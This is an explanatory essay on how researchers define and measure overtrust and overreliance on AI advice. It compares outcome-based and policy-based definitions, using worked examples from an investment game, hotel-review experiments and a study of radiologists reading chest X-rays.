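# Defining overtrust and overreliance on AI advice when the right amount of trust is unknown

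## Trust, reliance and the need for a standard

People now make many decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or a programmer sees a suggested block of code, and the person then decides what to do. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and economics who study how people use such advice often write about overtrust, which means trusting an adviser more than it deserves, and overreliance, which means acting on its advice more than one should. The opposite errors, distrust and underreliance, are also harmful because a person who ignores good advice does worse than they could have done.

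The concern is older than present-day AI. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-used review of why people use or refuse automatic systems, begins with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers and so put the benefits of the automation at risk.

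### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. A person expects that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the adviser recommends. Lee and See connect the two with a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances permit.

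In 1995, Roger Mayer and colleagues instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it closer to an intention. Lee and See call this the most widely accepted definition, but object that it confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload or self-confidence, which also influence whether people rely on a machine. Under both definitions, trust and reliance can each occur without the other.

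*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of reliance without trust. A judge distrusts COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, after a bad experience with it. The judge still bases the sentence on its score, perhaps because there is no alternative or because using the score relieves the judge of some responsibility. Anyone who saw only the sentences would wrongly conclude that the judge trusts the program.

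Trust without reliance is just as ordinary. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. Others find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An observer who saw them working by hand might wrongly attribute this to distrust.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured how closely trust in an AI system is related to reliance on it. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system predicted each outcome and was right for 11 of the 15. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. The correlation between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the system was only 0.25, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the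 other.

Agreement is a crude measure of reliance, since a participant who would have predicted "dropout" anyway agrees with the system without relying on it. But about half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the prediction, so Spillner and colleagues could count how often these participants changed their answer when the prediction differed. The correlation with reported trust was again 0.25. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the system, but they relied on it no more or less than the others did. The scenario was imaginary and wrong answers had no consequences, so the exact correlation may not hold in a real office. Still, it is so low that questionnaire scores and records of what people did cannot replace each other.

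Researchers use these terms more loosely than this evidence warrants. Lee and See apply "overtrust" to the attitude. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of experiments on trust in AI, apply it to relying on a system when one should not, which is behaviour. Spillner and colleagues also use it for behaviour, namely accepting incorrect recommendations. It is safer to keep "overtrust" for the attitude and "overreliance" for the act, because the judge in the COMPAS example may well have overrelied on the system but certainly did not overtrust it.

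### What "over" refers to

Overtrust and overreliance mean trusting or relying on something more than is appropriate. Suppose a person follows an AI system's advice on nine yes-or-no questions out of ten. That figure alone doesn't show whether they follow it too often. If the advice is almost always right, they might do better to follow it more often, but if it is right only half the time, they might as well toss a coin. Judging that someone overtrusts the system therefore requires comparing how much they trust it with a standard, which is the amount of trust that would be appropriate.

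The usual standard for judging trust is some property of the adviser. Visser and colleagues distinguish trust, which a person has, from trustworthiness, the property of a system that justifies trusting it. Lee and See use the system's capability as the standard. Their account can be pictured as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches capability.

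Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. If a navigation system gives the right position 80% of the time and the crew expects 99%, the crew's trust is badly calibrated, and they overtrust the system.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The same crew might work with three navigation systems that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, but expect them to be right 78%, 80% and 82% of the time. The crew ranks the systems correctly, but its trust varies much less than their capability, so it trusts the worst system far too much and the best one too little.

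Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and conditions. With high functional specificity, the crew trusts some of the system's functions, such as its position readings, but not others, such as its collision warnings. With high temporal specificity, the crew's trust changes with conditions, for example falling when the satellite signal weakens. A crew with neither has one general opinion of the equipment.

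The three terms interact, so whether people overtrust a system depends on the task and conditions for which its capability is measured. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time in open water and 65% near the coast, and a crew spends half its time in each and expects the system to be right 80% of the time everywhere. The crew's trust is perfectly calibrated on average over the voyage, but it is too high near the coast and too low in open water.

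The diagonal on the graph also makes sense only if trust and capability share a scale, and often they do not. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the average trust score was 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, for a system that was right 73% of the time. No rule converts one number into the other, so nobody can say whether 3.22 was too high. With two systems, researchers can at least check whether people trust the more accurate one more. For a single system whose trustworthiness stays the same, Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is difficult to evaluate. Researchers can get a common unit by asking people what percentage of answers they expect to be right, as in the navigation examples. But this measures a belief about the system, which in Lee and See's scheme is only something that trust is formed from.

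Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to behaviour in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. They define overreliance as relying on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, beyond their capabilities. It covers accepting a wrong output, which some researchers treat as the whole definition, and handing over a decision that one should have kept. Their example is a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole, deferring to the model despite having the expertise to act differently. They describe such behaviour as typically unintentional, in that the programmer did not set out to give up responsibility for the code.

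Lee and See thus define overtrust by a person's attitude, while Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance by what the person does. Applying either definition requires knowing what the system can do.

That demand is reasonable for a ship's navigation system, which has a narrow job and whose readings engineers can compare with the ship's true position. A language model answers questions of almost any kind, and it may be good at one and poor at the next. Its answer may also be half right, or a matter of opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves point out that overreliance becomes harder to detect when people ask a model about life choices, creative decisions or ethical judgements, which have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Someone who changes career on a chatbot's advice may be relying on it far beyond its capabilities, and so meet the definition, without anyone being able to establish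 this.

### An investment game with an adviser

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) studies trust between strangers with a simple game that makes the problem exact. Two anonymous players each start with $10. The first may send any part of their $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The second player then chooses how much to return, if anything. A second player who cares only about money keeps everything, so a first player who expects this sends nothing.

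Real players behaved differently. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent something. The average across all 32 was $5.16, and they ended up about 50 cents worse off on average as a result. First players could not tell which kind of partner they had, and partners varied widely. Of the 28 second players who were sent more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than their partner had sent.

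A simpler version, which Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023), in *Overtrust in Algorithms*, use to study AI advice, leaves each player two options. The investor keeps the stake or hands over all of it. If the investor hands it over, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient either keeps everything or returns half. With a stake of $10, the payoffs are these:

| Investor's choice | Recipient's choice | Investor ends with | Recipient receives |
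|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | none | $10 | $0 |
| Invest | Return half | $15 | $15 |
| Invest | Keep everything | $0 | $30 |

Let *s* be the stake and *p* the probability that the recipient returns half. Investing pays 1.5*s* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5*ps*. Keeping the stake leaves the investor with *s*. A risk-neutral investor, meaning one who cares only about the average amount of money, should invest if 1.5*ps* is greater than *s*, that is, if *p* is greater than 2/3, whatever the stake. The threshold is above one half because the investor could lose the whole stake but gain only half of it, so the gain has to be more than twice as likely as the loss. For example, investing $10 pays $9 on average at *p* = 0.6 and $10.50 at *p* = 0.7.

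The two-thirds threshold applies only to this kind of investor. A cautious investor who values each sum in the game by its square root, a standard way to model risk aversion, should invest only if *p* exceeds about 0.82. An investor who wants the recipient to do well may accept a *p* below two thirds, since handing over the stake triples the money the two have between them.

An AI adviser now recommends "invest" or "keep" before the investor decides. "Invest" is correct if this recipient would return half, and "keep" is correct if the recipient would not. The adviser's reliability is the probability that its recommendation is correct. Suppose a long record shows that when the adviser recommended "invest", 80 in 100 recipients returned half. A risk-neutral investor with no other information should follow that advice, which returns $12 on average for every $10 invested. One who expects 95 in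 100 recipients to return half overtrusts the adviser but is still right to invest. If the record instead shows 55 in 100, the same advice returns $8.25 on average, and an investor who follows it believing the figure is 80 both overtrusts and overrelies.

Advice to keep the money can be less reliable than advice to invest and still be worth following. Even if 60 in 100 of the recipients it applies to would have returned half, so that the advice is wrong more often than right, investing in them would bring only $9 on average, which is less than the investor gets by keeping the money. How reliable the advice needs to be depends on the payoffs as well as on the adviser.

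All these verdicts relied on the adviser's record. Suppose instead that the investor is meeting the adviser for the first time and has no information about how well it predicts recipients. The adviser says "invest", the investor hands over $10, and the recipient keeps all $30. An adviser that is right 80 times in 100 will produce this result in one case out of five, and one that is right 55 times in 100 will produce it in nearly half of all cases, so the loss could have come from either. The investor made a sound decision and had bad luck if the adviser was the more accurate one, but should have kept the money if it was the other. On a capability definition, one of these descriptions may well be true, but neither the investor nor anybody watching can tell which. This leaves open what "too much trust" can mean when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

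## Overreliance as accepting wrong advice

Under the most common definition, a person overrelies on an adviser by accepting a wrong recommendation and underrelies by rejecting a right one. Applying this definition requires eventually finding out whether each recommendation was right, but not knowing how reliable the adviser is. On this outcome definition, the investor who followed an unknown adviser and lost $10 overrelied on it, whether the adviser is right 80 or 55 times in 100.

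*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, gives the acceptance of incorrect output as part of the typical definition, alongside handing over decisions when that is inappropriate. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, also report that most studies judge reliance by outcomes. The definition has four cases:

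| | Person accepts the recommendation | Person rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance on the adviser | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

### Telling reliance from agreement

The table leaves out what the person would have decided without the advice. Suppose an AI system that screens for dengue fever clears a patient who has the disease, and the doctor accepts the result and sends the patient home. If the doctor had suspected dengue but deferred to the system, the advice caused the mistake. If the doctor had already ruled dengue out, the mistake would have happened anyway. The table classifies both cases as overreliance.

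Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two as Spillner and colleagues did for half of their participants, by asking for an answer before the advice as well as after it. They leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, since agreement alone is no evidence of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a later study that mentions dengue screening as an example, follows the same rule. On a yes-or-no question, either the person or the adviser must be right whenever they disagree, and Schemmer and colleagues define one measure for each possibility:

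- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the adviser was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the adviser's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was first right and the adviser was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept their own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who scores 1 on both always recognises whose answer is right. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical ideal, because some of an adviser's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

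Asking people for a first answer changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may stick to it, and so rely on the adviser less than they otherwise would. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI system comes in. For example, a doctor who sees the screening result and the patient's file together has no first answer to record.

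### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an adviser disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The adviser is right on 80 of them and the person is right on the other 20. The person cannot tell which are which and follows the advice 90% of the time. On average, they switch to the adviser's answer on 72 of the 80 questions where the adviser is right and on 18 of the 20 where it is wrong. That makes 18 cases of overreliance and 8 of underreliance. Relative AI reliance is 72/80, or 0.9, and relative self-reliance is 2/20, or 0.1.

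These figures seem to describe somebody who gives in too easily. Of the person's 26 mistakes, 18 are overreliance, and they kept a right answer only one time in ten. Yet they would do worse if they followed the advice less often:

| Share of advice followed | Right answers | Overreliance | Underreliance | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
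| 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 74 | 18 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each time the person follows the advice instead of their own judgement, they have an 80% chance of gaining a right answer and a 20% chance of losing one. Always following the advice therefore produces the most right answers and the most overreliance. An earlier paper by Schoeffer's group, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (2023), argues more generally that if people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, following more of them still raises expected accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues agree that when an adviser's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate.

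*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds this conflict in published experiments. People with AI support often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too little. But when researchers sort the errors by the outcome definition, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, so the same people appear to follow it too much. The policy definition compares how often people follow advice with how often the available information justifies following it. It would classify the person in the example as underrelying.

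Each of Schemmer and colleagues' measures means little without the other. They add up to 1 in every row of the table because a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A sum clearly above 1 is evidence that the person switches more readily when the adviser is right.

This changes how we should read the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures. They asked 200 people to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI system's recommendation. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the system. The system was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

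Among participants who saw no highlighting, relative AI reliance averaged 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%. This means they switched to the AI's advice about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong. They were reluctant to switch at all and showed hardly any ability to tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Among participants who saw the highlighting, the figures were 38.87% and 69.45%, so they switched about 39% of the time when the advice was right and about 31% when it was wrong. That gap hints at some discernment, but the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

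Schemmer and colleagues also describe the low relative AI reliance as severe underreliance. However, participants were right on 54% to 56% of the reviews before they saw any advice, while the system was right on 50%, so ignoring the system completely would have worked slightly better than always following it. Although participants rejected a lot of correct advice, it is doubtful that they should have followed the system more often, unless they could have learned to spot its errors.

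### How researchers count overreliance now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. In 20 of the 22, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of overreliance, and 8 a rate of underreliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance and 9 measured relative self-reliance.

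The experiments used three definitions of overreliance. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up with the adviser's wrong answer has overrelied, even if it was their own answer from the start. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which excludes cases where the person started with that answer. The remaining two classified cases by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. They call dropping a wrong answer for the adviser's right one "beneficial over-reliance", although under the other two approaches this is what people should do.

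Researchers who count the same events may still divide the count by different totals. Raees and Papangelis's formula for overreliance divides the number of switches to wrong advice by the number of all disagreements. For the person with 100 disagreements, this gives 18%. Dividing the same 18 switches by the 20 cases in which the advice was wrong gives 90%. If the person and the adviser also gave the same wrong answer to ten further questions, the traditional count would rise from 18 to 28, although the advice changed none of those ten answers.

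Published rates are therefore hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, reports that wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, and that they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get help. Comparing the 1.7% with another study's overreliance rate requires checking what each is a percentage of. The same term can also have different meanings. Passi and colleagues take "correct AI reliance" from Schemmer and colleagues, but include cases in which the person was right all along.

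### Judging a choice by its result

Researchers could settle these differences by agreeing on a formula, but the outcome definition would still judge a choice by information that the person did not have when they made it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this "outcome-graded" reliance. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure of an answer, that person should clearly follow the system. About once in 100,000 cases the system will be wrong, and following it will count as overreliance.

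The definition can also classify identical choices differently. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with the same details, and an AI system predicts that both borrowers are unlikely to default. One borrower repays the loan and the other defaults. A lender who accepted both predictions relied appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, although no one could have told the two applications apart. Similarly, an investor who always follows "invest" from the adviser with the 80% record overrelies in one case out of five, though all these bets are equally good.

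The definition is defensible if "overreliance" is just a name for accepted errors and implies no blame for the lender. But the word suggests that the person should have relied less, and researchers often use the rate to argue for interventions that make people more sceptical. The lender could have avoided the bad loan only by following a rule that would also have refused the good one.

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports a less artificial case, in which the rate at which teams gave up a right answer was 1.7% overall but more than 10% when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement between advisers is normally a reason to believe them, unless they tend to make the same mistakes. Some of these teams may have been gullible and others may have responded sensibly to misleading evidence, but the count of wrong switches does not distinguish between them.

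Guo and colleagues add that every acceptance of wrong advice counts equally under the definition. Suppose one person gives up an answer with a 49% chance of being right for advice with a 51% chance, and another gives up an answer with a 95% chance for advice with a 5% chance. If the advice is wrong both times, each person has overrelied once, though the first choice was reasonable and the second was a serious misjudgement.

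Fok and Weld also object that the outcome definition can give the same score to people whose decisions differ in accuracy. They imagine Avery and Blake sorting images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI adviser is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see whether a recommendation is correct. Each accepts the right recommendations and otherwise decides alone. Out of 100 images, each gets 10 right by following the adviser. Of the other 90, Avery is expected to get 72 right and Blake 45, for an overall accuracy of 82% and 55%. The outcome definition still gives both a perfect score, because neither ever accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice.

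This example is less damaging than the loan applications. Avery and Blake use the advice in the same way, and the gap of 27 percentage points comes entirely from their own skill at the task, so a measure of reliance arguably should rate them equally. But a perfect score doesn't show that someone makes good decisions. Blake answers 45 of the 100 images wrongly, and all 45 count as appropriate reliance because Blake rejected a wrong recommendation each time before making a different mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues also want researchers to distinguish reliance from the quality of decisions, but their reason is that people who follow advice too often or too seldom can sometimes still decide more accurately than the AI system would alone.

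### Where the definition is adequate

The outcome definition cannot be applied when nobody knows the right answer. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies, if not all, assume that a right answer is available and that each output is either fully right or fully wrong. Both assumptions often fail for systems that generate text, code or images. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly applied these measures to classification tasks with a fixed answer. The right answer can be unknown even in the investment game, because if the adviser says "keep" and the investor obeys, nobody learns whether the recipient would have returned half.

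The definition has advantages when the correct answers are known. Schemmer and colleagues' version requires only the person's first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer, so researchers don't have to estimate what the person believed or should have believed. The count also measures a harm directly. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer but misses it because of wrong AI advice. A hospital would want to know how often this happens even if each physician had good reason to follow the system.

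The definition also distinguishes between cases where the rate of following is the same. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an adviser gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven of the ten. If the person follows the seven correct ones and rejects the other three, all ten decisions are correct. If they follow the three wrong ones and four of the correct ones, only four decisions are correct. The person follows 70% of the advice in both cases, but overrelies three times in the second and never in the first.

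The definition is most useful for comparing groups within one experiment, where everyone answers the same questions with the same advice and the researchers use a single formula. If a group that sees a new kind of explanation switches to wrong advice less often than the other groups, and switches to right advice at least as often, then it has used the advice better. A researcher can establish this without knowing how reliable the adviser is on other questions.

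## Overreliance as following advice more often than the information justifies

Under the policy definition, whether people use advice well depends on what they could have known when they decided. In Fok and Weld's version, called "strategy-graded" reliance, people should follow an adviser whenever they can expect it to do better than they would alone. By this standard, the lender used advice equally well on the two identical loan applications.

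Fok and Weld describe several levels of information on which people can base their expectations of an adviser. Someone who knows only the past record should defer to whoever has been right more often, themselves or the adviser, but this can never beat the better of the two working alone. Knowing the details of the case makes it possible to do better. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but goes wrong in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. The recommendation itself can also help. If an adviser rarely raises false alarms, people can accept its alarms and scrutinize only the cases it clears.

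Fok and Weld don't say which of these levels should set the standard. They also warn that a person who misjudges their own accuracy relative to the adviser's may do worse by applying the rule.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. They treat the person's own answer and the adviser's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The reliance level, written *γ*, is the probability of choosing the adviser's answer when the two differ:

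*γ* = Pr(final answer = adviser's answer | adviser's answer ≠ own answer)

The standard is the reliance level of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. This hypothetical decision-maker sees the case, the person's answer and the adviser's answer, and knows how often the person and the adviser are each right in cases of that kind. It uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to choose the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person overrelies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies if it is lower.

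The calculation requires the person's own answer. In the published version of the framework, Guo and colleagues assume that people make a prediction before they see the advice. In a revised version, they assume only that people have an inner model from which they could make one. In both versions, the person must choose either their own answer or the adviser's, so the framework doesn't fit someone who estimates a house price and settles on a figure between the two.

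A difference in reliance levels can look serious and cost almost nothing. If an adviser is right in 51 of 100 yes-or-no disagreements and nothing distinguishes the cases, a person who never follows it is as far from the appropriate level as possible, yet loses only two right answers. Guo and colleagues therefore measure errors by the payoff they cost, using four scores:

| Score | How it is obtained |
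|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the adviser or never follow it, whichever scores higher |
| Benchmark | Let the ideal decision-maker choose case by case |
| Constrained benchmark | Let the ideal decision-maker choose the cases, but make it follow the adviser as often as the person did |
| Actual score | Record what the person achieved |

To obtain the constrained benchmark, the analyst ranks the disagreements by how much better the adviser's answer is likely to be than the person's. The ideal decision-maker follows the adviser from the top of the list down until it has followed the adviser as often as the person did.

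The gap between the benchmark and the actual score has two parts. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and comes from following the adviser too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the actual score, and comes from following the adviser in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is what the ideal decision-maker gains by considering each case separately. A loss of 0.5 equals half of that gain.

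### The 100 disagreements under this definition

In the earlier example, the adviser was right in 80 of 100 disagreements and the person followed it 90% of the time. If each right answer earns one point and nothing about a question shows who is likely to be right, the ideal decision-maker always follows the adviser and scores 80. The person scores 74, so they underrely, even though they wrongly switched 18 times and wrongly refused to switch only 8 times. The outcome definition would say they overrely, because someone who follows most advice accepts most of the wrong answers and refuses few of the right ones.

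All six lost points come from following the adviser too rarely, since an ideal decision-maker limited to following it 90% of the time would also score 74. The normalised losses are undefined, however, because they are divided by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, which are both 80.

The losses become defined once a feature of the questions helps predict who is right. Suppose 80 of the disagreements concern science, where the adviser is right on 72, and 20 concern sport, where it is right on 8. The adviser's overall record is still 80 out of 100, but the ideal decision-maker now follows it on science and rejects it on sport, scoring 72 + 12 = 84 with a reliance level of 80%. The person, who ignores the subject and follows 90% of the advice on both, still scores 74 and now overrelies.

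An ideal decision-maker limited to a reliance level of 90% would follow all the advice on science and half of the advice on sport, for an expected score of 72 + 4 + 6 = 82. Reliance loss is therefore (84 − 82)/4 = 0.5, and discrimination loss is (82 − 74)/4 = 2. The person's main problem is ignoring the subject, which lowers their expected score four times as much as following advice too often.

Simply following less advice would not help this person. If they reduced their reliance to the "appropriate" 80% but still ignored the subject, they would no longer overrely under the definition, but they would score only 68, with six fewer right answers than before. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trying to reduce one of the losses will probably affect the other.

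### Three experiments reanalysed

Researchers who apply the framework to real data have to estimate what the ideal decision-maker would know. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with AI advice. The analyst uses these 4,000 decisions to calculate how often the person and the AI were right for each combination of defendant's profile, human answer and AI answer.

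This works poorly when every case is different, as with written reviews. The analyst then has only one known outcome for each combination, so the calculated ideal matches that outcome perfectly. In the example with 100 disagreements, it would get all 100 right, which brings back the hindsight that the policy definition was meant to remove. Guo and colleagues call this estimate an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and testing the result on held-out data. They use the upper bound for their main results and report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

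They reanalysed three published experiments and found a different problem in each. In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's own score. Participants with AI advice scored lower than the AI under all five kinds of assistance. In most cases, even an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI only as often as they did would have scored lower than the AI, so the participants followed it too rarely.

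The group that was told the AI's accuracy did better than a group that saw a heatmap of influential words, because its discrimination loss was smaller and its reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was likely to do better. That explanation is uncertain, because the overall figure is the same for every review and can't show people which reviews the AI is less reliable on.

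In an experiment published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal's group suspected that the explanations made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so an intervention that only made them more sceptical would have addressed the smaller problem.

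In the remaining experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (also 2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right rate of following advice without helping them choose when to follow it.

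### Doctors compared with a Bayesian standard

Guo and colleagues record which of two answers a person chooses. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead measured how much weight doctors give to an AI's evidence. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various medical conditions from chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental setup, the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

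The AI agreed with the diagnostic standard more closely than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best combination of human and AI judgements would have scored 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to those predictions but didn't become more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI's predictions gave high confidence that a condition was absent, and fell when the predictions were uncertain.

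A Bayesian with correct beliefs would not have this problem, because extra information can't make such a person's decisions worse on average. To find out where the radiologists departed from this ideal, Agarwal and colleagues modelled their estimates in terms of odds. A probability of 80%, for instance, is odds of 4 to 1. Taking logarithms makes it possible to add up the evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from own reading

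For the ideal Bayesian, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to the doctor's own reading. The best-fitting model of the radiologists had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. In that model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

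These errors can pull in opposite directions, so a person can give the AI too little weight and still move too far towards it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds by 4. Most of the evidence behind that prediction is a shadow the radiologist has already considered, so the prediction should multiply the odds by only 1.2, giving a probability of about 55%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI a weight of 0.26 multiplies the odds by 4 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.43, and arrives at 59%.

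Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to someone who otherwise gave the evidence full weight:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate in the right direction, but no further than justified | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
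| Moves it in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The error is the distance between the reported probability and the diagnostic standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement in the first group roughly cancels the deterioration in the others. The term "underreliant" fits the average weight the radiologists gave the AI, but telling them to trust it more would be poor advice for many of these readings.

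Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the diagnostic standard, which they explicitly say is not the ground truth. The findings held up under several other ways of constructing the standard, but a mistake shared by most experts would go unnoticed.

### Whose information counts

The radiologists saw figures for the AI's performance, a comparison with other radiologists and 50 example cases with its output. They also knew that it used only the X-ray, so they had reason to expect some overlap with their own reading. But they could hardly have known how large the overlap was. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it with a machine-learning model trained on the radiologists' answers and the diagnostic standard. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned properly from mistaken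 beliefs about the AI.

Guo and colleagues' benchmark raises the same difficulty, because the analyst calculates it from the joint distribution of human, AI and correct answers. The person making the decision usually doesn't see this record of how often each combination occurs. In the hotel review experiment, only one of the five groups was told the AI's accuracy. The others may have followed the AI too rarely by the analyst's standard while making reasonable use of what they knew.

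To prevent this mismatch, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) proposes that experiments give participants enough information to identify, at least in principle, the decision that researchers will treat as correct. If participants then fall short, researchers can attribute the failure to how they used the information. This condition is reasonable for a laboratory, where researchers control what participants learn, but someone who asks a new chatbot for advice at home has no experimenter to tell them how accurate its advice has been.

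The choice of information can reverse the verdict. Take the person with 100 disagreements again, and suppose they have used only an older version of the adviser, which was right in 40 of 100 disagreements with them. The developers have since replaced it without telling anyone. The person's behaviour is the same in each row of this table:

| Information that sets the standard | Appropriate reliance level | Verdict on following 90% |
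|---|---|---|
| The new adviser's overall record (80 of 100) | 100% | Underreliance |
| Its record for science and sport separately | 80% | Overreliance |
| The person's experience of the old version (40 of 100) | 0% | Overreliance |

Following the advice was a bad policy given what the person knew, but it happened to work. They scored 74, whereas the policy their evidence supported would have scored 20.

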